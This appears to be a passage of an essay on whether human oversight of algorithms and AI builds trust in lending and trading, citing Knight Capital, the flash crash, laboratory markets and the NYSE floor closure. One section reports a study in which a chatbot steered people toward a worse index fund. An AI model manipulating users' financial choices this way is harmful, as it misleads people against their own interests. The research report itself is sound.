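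Authority and time won't help much if the bank rewards the wrong thing. The Chinese lender put up a large screen that showed each officer's progress, and officers who had fallen behind made worse decisions. In July 2024, it began to weight the default rate of officers' recent loans and the number of loans they approved equally in their evaluations. After that, some kinds of soft information added more value, and ties of origin did less damage. But pressure to keep up with colleagues, algorithm aversion and fatigue did more harm. The company also separated its loan department from its sales department around the same time, so Chen and colleagues can't attribute all of these changes to the new policy.

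Reviewers also need feedback, because they can't learn when to override an AI if they never find out whether they were right. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained about the lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Dargnies and co-authors ran an experiment with 754 managers, also summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue*. When managers learned how well they had chosen job candidates, the share who handed the decision to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%, which suggests that many had overestimated their own ability.

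Lenders find it hard to give loan officers balanced feedback. An officer finds out when a loan she approved defaults, but not when an applicant she refused would have repaid, so she learns to be cautious. A bank could correct this by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would narrowly have refused, and telling reviewers how many repaid. The bank would lose some money on defaults, but it would learn about wrongful refusals, the mistakes that harm applicants most.

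### Whether customers can tell

Customers can hardly tell whether a reviewer checks decisions carefully or approves everything. They receive a decision and perhaps a note saying that a member of staff has checked it, which they may not notice.

People can struggle to judge financial advice even when they have all the relevant facts. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants read that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. If people can miss the difference between two funds they are comparing directly, they have little chance of judging a human reviewer they never meet.

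A refusal letter that discussed details of the applicant's file, such as severance pay, used to be reasonable evidence that someone had read it, but a language model can now write such a letter in seconds. The override rate, which is the share of AI decisions that reviewers change, is also weak evidence that reviewers improve decisions, because it counts bad overrides as well as good ones. To show that its reviewers help, a bank would have to publish how many errors they fixed and how many they introduced, separately for approvals and refusals.

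Supervisors and auditors can find out much more than customers can, including how long each file was open, how often the reviewer asked the applicant a question and what happened to the loans she changed. If the records show that a clerk approved 300 recommendations in an hour, she spent an average of 12 seconds on each. Her customers would still have been told that a member of staff checked their application, just as they would after a careful review.

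## Whether human control makes trading and markets more trusted

Twelve seconds is probably too short for a clerk to review a loan application carefully, but a trader who takes that long to react may be far too late. Trading software can send thousands of orders in that time, and other firms' software may have responded before anyone has read the first one. Buyers and sellers on a stock exchange also rarely know whether the other side is a person or a program, so a human can't reassure them as a banker can reassure a saver.

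Investors' confidence in the market can also vary. A pension fund might hold fewer shares if it feared that one firm's faulty software could halve their price within hours. If human control prevents such failures, or investors believe it does, it could raise confidence in the market even though nobody approves individual trades.

### Where people control trading software

Suppose the pension fund asks a broker to sell €50 million of shares. The broker's algorithm splits the sale into thousands of small orders and sends them over several hours. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets EU rules for this kind of trading, gives people several jobs but doesn't require them to approve each order.

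The broker must first test the algorithm, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its release. Automatic pre-trade checks then reject any order that fails them, for example because its price is too far from the market's or its value is too large. If the algorithm repeats a trade too many times, the system must shut off until a staff member turns it back on.

While the algorithm is running, the trader in charge of it and someone from risk control must both watch for signs of disorderly trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds. In an emergency, the broker must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange at once, an ability called "kill functionality" in the regulation. This can't reverse trades already made. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and they are in the FCA's handbook.

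A person is in the loop when the algorithm is released or restarted, and on the loop, supervising it, the rest of the time. Software blocks bad orders using criteria that people set in advance.

The American market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, works in a similar way. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name, and the broker didn't check the orders first. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders if they exceed a credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply, so a named person is responsible for the system as a whole.

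### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was already subject to the market access rule when it lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC described what happened in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician forgot the eighth. When the market opened, orders reaching that server set off a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function kept sending orders because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes. At one second per order, a person would have needed 46 days without a break to approve them all.

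Knight did have people watching. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm didn't treat them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff also monitored Knight's positions on a screen that didn't show the limits or raise an alarm when the firm exceeded them. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old function too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the engineers misdiagnosed the problem and made it worse.

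Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $50 million even if an alert supervisor had found the right switch in five minutes. An automatic limit would have stopped the trading much sooner. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

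Several large brokers, including TD Ameritrade, stopped sending orders to Knight. Some came back within days, once it had found emergency funding. This is a small piece of evidence about trust between financial firms. It suggests the brokers cared a great deal about whether Knight could pay, but it doesn't show whether they cared who supervised its software.

### Confidence after the flash crash

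In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices across the American market plunged within minutes and recovered much of the loss almost as quickly. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the market was already unsettled when a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The company's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which people placed some of the orders by hand, had taken more than five hours.

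The person in charge at the seller chose to sell and to use an algorithm with no price limit. Other firms also had human oversight, and it contributed to the crash. As prices fell, many firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could work out what was happening. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed so many buyers that some shares traded for a penny. The futures market began to recover after its exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, which gave people little time to react.

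The flash crash may have damaged investors' confidence. That September, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, pointed out that investors had taken money out of stock mutual funds every week since May. Fund flows are a good measure of confidence because they show what people did with their savings. But Greece's debt crisis was also frightening investors at the time, and Americans had already been withdrawing money from US stock funds in 2008 and 2009. The withdrawals don't show how much of the damage came from the crash.

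We can learn even less from them about human control. Regulators responded to the crash mainly by adding automatic protections, including pauses in trading when a single share's price moved too far. Even if someone showed that these changes restored confidence, that would be evidence for the effect of circuit breakers rather than human supervision.

### Markets where people can stop their robots

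Laboratory markets let researchers vary human control while keeping other things the same. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues gave 137 participants at two Australian universities cash and shares to trade with each other, usually in groups of eight. Each share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents in each of 15 periods and then became worthless, so its true value started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents a period. Prices in this kind of market tend to rise far above the true value and then crash.

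In some sessions, people traded only by hand. In others, they could also launch simple robots that bought or sold at prices they had chosen. Some participants could stop their robots at any time, while others had to let them run until the end of the period. A third group couldn't stop their robots either, and paid a penalty if they didn't launch one in time.

| | By hand only | Robots people could stop | Robots people couldn't stop | Unstoppable robots, with a penalty for not using one |
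|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Average gap between price and true value (cents) | 179 | 172 | 209 | 161 |
| Orders per period | 162 | 127 | 93 | 171 |
| Trades per period | 34 | 30 | 20 | 45 |

The researchers had expected robots to bring prices closer to the true value, because people would have to plan ahead. They found no significant difference in price accuracy between any of the groups, even though people who could stop their robots halted about five out of every six they launched. Spreads were wider with robots for the first ten periods. Sudden jumps and crashes were significantly more common than in manual trading only when people had to use robots.

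Most of these results concern market quality, or how well a market sets prices and matches buyers with sellers. The number of trades comes closer to measuring confidence, since it shows how willing people were to take part. When robots were optional, participants traded less if they couldn't stop them, as one would expect if a stop button made people feel safer. But traders who can't stop a robot also have a good reason to launch fewer of them, whatever they think of the market. Only three sessions combined optional robots with no stop button, and the fall in orders wasn't statistically significant. Participants in the three sessions with a penalty couldn't stop their robots either, yet they traded more than any other group.

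In the experiment by Asparouhova and colleagues, the odds of a price crash were about 65% lower when at least one side of a trade had placed its order by hand. However, the odds of a sudden price rise were roughly twice as high when a small manual order triggered the trade. People chose when to trade by hand, so the lower odds of a crash may reflect that they did it more at calm moments.

The robots also followed fixed instructions and couldn't learn. An AI agent that changed its strategy during the session would be harder for its owner to supervise, but might need less supervision.

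Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested whether people trade differently when they merely think an algorithm might be present. They recruited 216 men, mostly students at the University of Jena in Germany, for similar markets with six traders each. Everyone saw a word cloud of what earlier participants expected from a trading algorithm. One group then learned that all the traders were human. The others learned that an algorithm might be among them, though half of their markets had none. The researchers compared that half with the first group's markets, so all the traders in the comparison were human.

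Prices stayed closer to the true value when people thought they might be trading with an algorithm. Under the researchers' statistical model, the odds that this difference was real were 20,000 to one. There was also weak evidence that trades followed each other more quickly. The possibility of an algorithm evidently didn't deter people from trading, but they had few alternatives in the laboratory.

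People may have trusted the market more because they expected the algorithm to be rational, or they may just get less excited when they think they are playing against a computer. Farjam and Kirchkamp consider both explanations, but they didn't ask about trust, so their experiment can't show which is right. The effect may also be unreliable, since Asparouhova and colleagues cite two later studies in which announcing that algorithms might be present made no difference to prices.

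Nobody in the German experiment supervised the algorithm. To test whether human control builds trust, a new version would tell half the participants that a person was watching the algorithm and could switch it off, then let all of them choose how much of their money to bring into the market.

### When the New York trading floor closed

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. Trading continued, for the first time without anyone on the floor, which created something close to a natural experiment. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025) compared NYSE-listed shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, an electronic exchange, before and after the closure. Because both exchanges were disrupted, the comparison helps separate the pandemic's effects from those of closing the floor.

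Spreads on NYSE shares widened compared with those on Nasdaq, and prices became less accurate. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors rose by 2–6%. The researchers infer from two partial reopenings that people share useful information in person that algorithms don't have. For example, a broker who hears that a large seller is nearly finished selling might advise a client to wait.

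Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the closing auction improved during the same closure. In this auction, the exchange matches buyers and sellers at a single price at the end of the day, and funds use that price to value their holdings. Before the auction, the exchange publishes estimates of the price and of how many shares will trade. Five minutes before the close, the shares matched so far amounted to 56% of the final volume when the floor was open and 84% when it was closed. The estimated price also became more accurate. Both improvements disappeared when the floor reopened in May.

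The reason was probably the floor brokers' privileges. Most traders had to submit their closing orders by 3:50pm, but floor brokers' clients could change theirs until ten seconds before the close. The published estimates left out the brokers' orders until 3:55pm, so everyone else was partly guessing. Software with the same privileges might have done just as much harm. The later version of *Vestigial Tails?*, published in *Management Science*, describes a trade-off between flexibility for some traders and accurate prices for everyone.

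An early version of Ringgenberg and colleagues' paper found that floor traders helped most around the opening and closing auctions, but Hu and Murphy found that they did harm around the closing auction. The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things, since a published estimate can become more accurate while trading around the auction gets more expensive. Hu and Murphy also suggest that privileges in the auction may help pay for the narrow spreads that some floor firms must offer during the day.

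Both studies measured market quality rather than trust. A spread can widen because dealers have lost confidence, but also because there are fewer dealers or because they know less. The NYSE called its auction "a process that's trusted because it works" while trying to fend off competitors. Hu and Murphy estimate that floor brokers' special closing orders earned the exchange at least $52 million in extra fees in 2018.

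Traders who distrusted an NYSE without people could have sent more of their orders to other exchanges, but they didn't do so in large numbers. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (May 2020) reports that closing the trading floor had not significantly reduced the NYSE's market share. Traders can move when they need to. The NYSE stopped trading for more than three and a half hours on 8 July 2015, and the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) shows that total trading in NYSE-listed shares was still within the normal range that day, because other venues took over.

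Market share is the closest thing to a measure of confidence in this episode, and it suggests that closing the floor didn't worry traders much. But traders knew the closure was temporary and had nothing to do with cutting costs. They also had little choice about where to trade in the closing auction, since nearly all closing trades take place on the exchange where a company is listed.

Floor brokers handle orders for clients rather than supervise AI. Designated market makers, the firms responsible for keeping trading in particular shares orderly, are closer to overseers because they help reopen trading after a sharp price move halts it. In its *Q1 2021 Options Review*, the NYSE reports that reopening prices were closer to later prices after these market makers returned to the floor in January 2021, and credits "increased oversight and judgment". The comparison is weak because the exchange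 sells this service and the market was busier and more volatile after they returned.

The human part of floor trading has shrunk since then. Lichoulas (2025), in *NYSE Closing Auction*, writes that since August 2025 floor brokers have entered their special closing orders only through systems that automate the entry. If this hasn't made prices around the close worse, the brokers' value didn't come from entering those orders by hand.

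### What large investors trust

Most of the money in these markets belongs to pension funds, insurers and other institutions, but there is little published evidence on whether they trust an AI-run fund more if a person can overrule it.

Hedge funds offer an older comparison between systematic funds, which trade by rules with little daily intervention, and discretionary funds, where people make the decisions. In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Harvey, Rattray and colleagues wrote that some large investors avoided systematic funds, possibly because of algorithm aversion. They found that the two kinds of fund performed similarly from 1996 to 2014 after adjusting for risk. Their account of investors' attitudes came from their own experience, not a survey, and some of them worked for Man Group, which sells systematic funds. Investors may also have avoided these funds because they couldn't understand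 the rules. In that case, a better explanation might reassure them more than a manager who could override the rules.

Fund flows alone wouldn't show whether human oversight makes investors trust AI more, because a fund that advertises human oversight may also have lower fees, a longer record or a more famous manager, and investors might be choosing it for any of these reasons. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking professional investors to divide a fixed sum among funds that differed only in whether a portfolio manager could overrule the AI. The surveys of retail customers are a poor substitute, because a pension fund's investment committee has to justify its choice to the fund's members, and after a loss it may help to tell them that a person was in charge.

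*Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders mostly expect to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They would like this to be true, but the point about relationships is plausible for some trades. An investor who wants to sell a very large block of bonds may phone a dealer she has known for years, because the price will fall if word gets out. She trusts him to be discreet, which has nothing to do with whether he can check an algorithm. The point about relationships also fits the finding that people on the NYSE floor exchanged information that algorithms lacked.

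In October 2026, speakers at a Bloomberg event stressed the importance of keeping a human in the loop. In *AI assistants for human overseers?*, Bowie (2026) asked in response how long that would last. His headline leaves open whether AI will assist human overseers or people will act as a check on AI that does the work.

The answer probably depends on the task. People stopped approving individual orders in fast share trading long ago, but they could go on approving large bond sales for many years, because a two-minute delay does little harm. Releasing a new algorithm and changing its limits can wait even longer. In these cases, a firm would be more likely to remove the person because AI had become better at the job than because the person was too slow. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that officials in May preferred overall accountability to checks on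 each output. Those officials would still want someone to answer for the result.

### Firms that fail together

All of these controls apply to one firm at a time. In April 2026, the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was studying what might happen when many firms' AI agents trade in the same market. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, described work with foreign authorities on simulations that would show when such agents might herd (all buy or sell together) and worsen a crisis. The work could also explore ways to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

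Breeden rejected the committee's accusation that the Bank had taken a "wait and see" approach. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the committee's chair thought the Bank was now "grasping the nettle to some extent". The letter gives no results from the simulations. It says the financial system hasn't yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatens its stability, but that the risk could grow quickly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

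Supervising each firm may not be enough. Suppose 20 funds each hold £100 million of the same bonds, and each uses an AI agent that has a 5% chance of misreading an ambiguous piece of news and selling everything. If the agents make their mistakes independently, one fund sells on average, and the others may well buy its bonds. Five or more sell together about once in every 390 such pieces of news. But if all 20 agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes, they all sell at once one time in 20, and £2 billion of bonds reaches a market with few buyers.

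The average amount sold is £100 million in both cases, and each fund's agent is wrong 5% of the time. A supervisor who thoroughly tested her own fund's agent would therefore get the same result whether or not the other funds used the same model, and she could not tell from that result that the second market was far more dangerous than the first.

Supervisors would help if they made different judgements from one another. If each independently stopped half of the mistaken sales, the funds would sell an average of £1 billion when the shared model failed, instead of £2 billion. This is one of the better arguments for keeping people involved in markets, since 20 people may make more varied decisions than 20 copies of the same model. But investors panicked together long before they had computers, and these supervisors would be reading the same news and watching the same prices fall, perhaps with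 the help of the same AI.

A supervisor who can't tell whether her AI agent is wrong may switch it off as a precaution. A kill switch cancels offers to buy as well as offers to sell, so if many supervisors use it at once, sellers have no buyers. This is roughly what happened in the flash crash, when many firms paused trading so their staff could think.

Someone therefore has to watch the market as a whole. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once, so that sellers aren't left without buyers, and regulators can ask firms which models they depend on. The Bank's simulations might show how many firms can safely use the same model. Investors can also check whether their managers share a model. A pension fund could lose money in all ten of its portfolios at the same time even if each of its ten asset managers has a person overseeing the AI. The fund would learn more about that risk by asking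 which model each manager uses than by asking whether a person oversees it.
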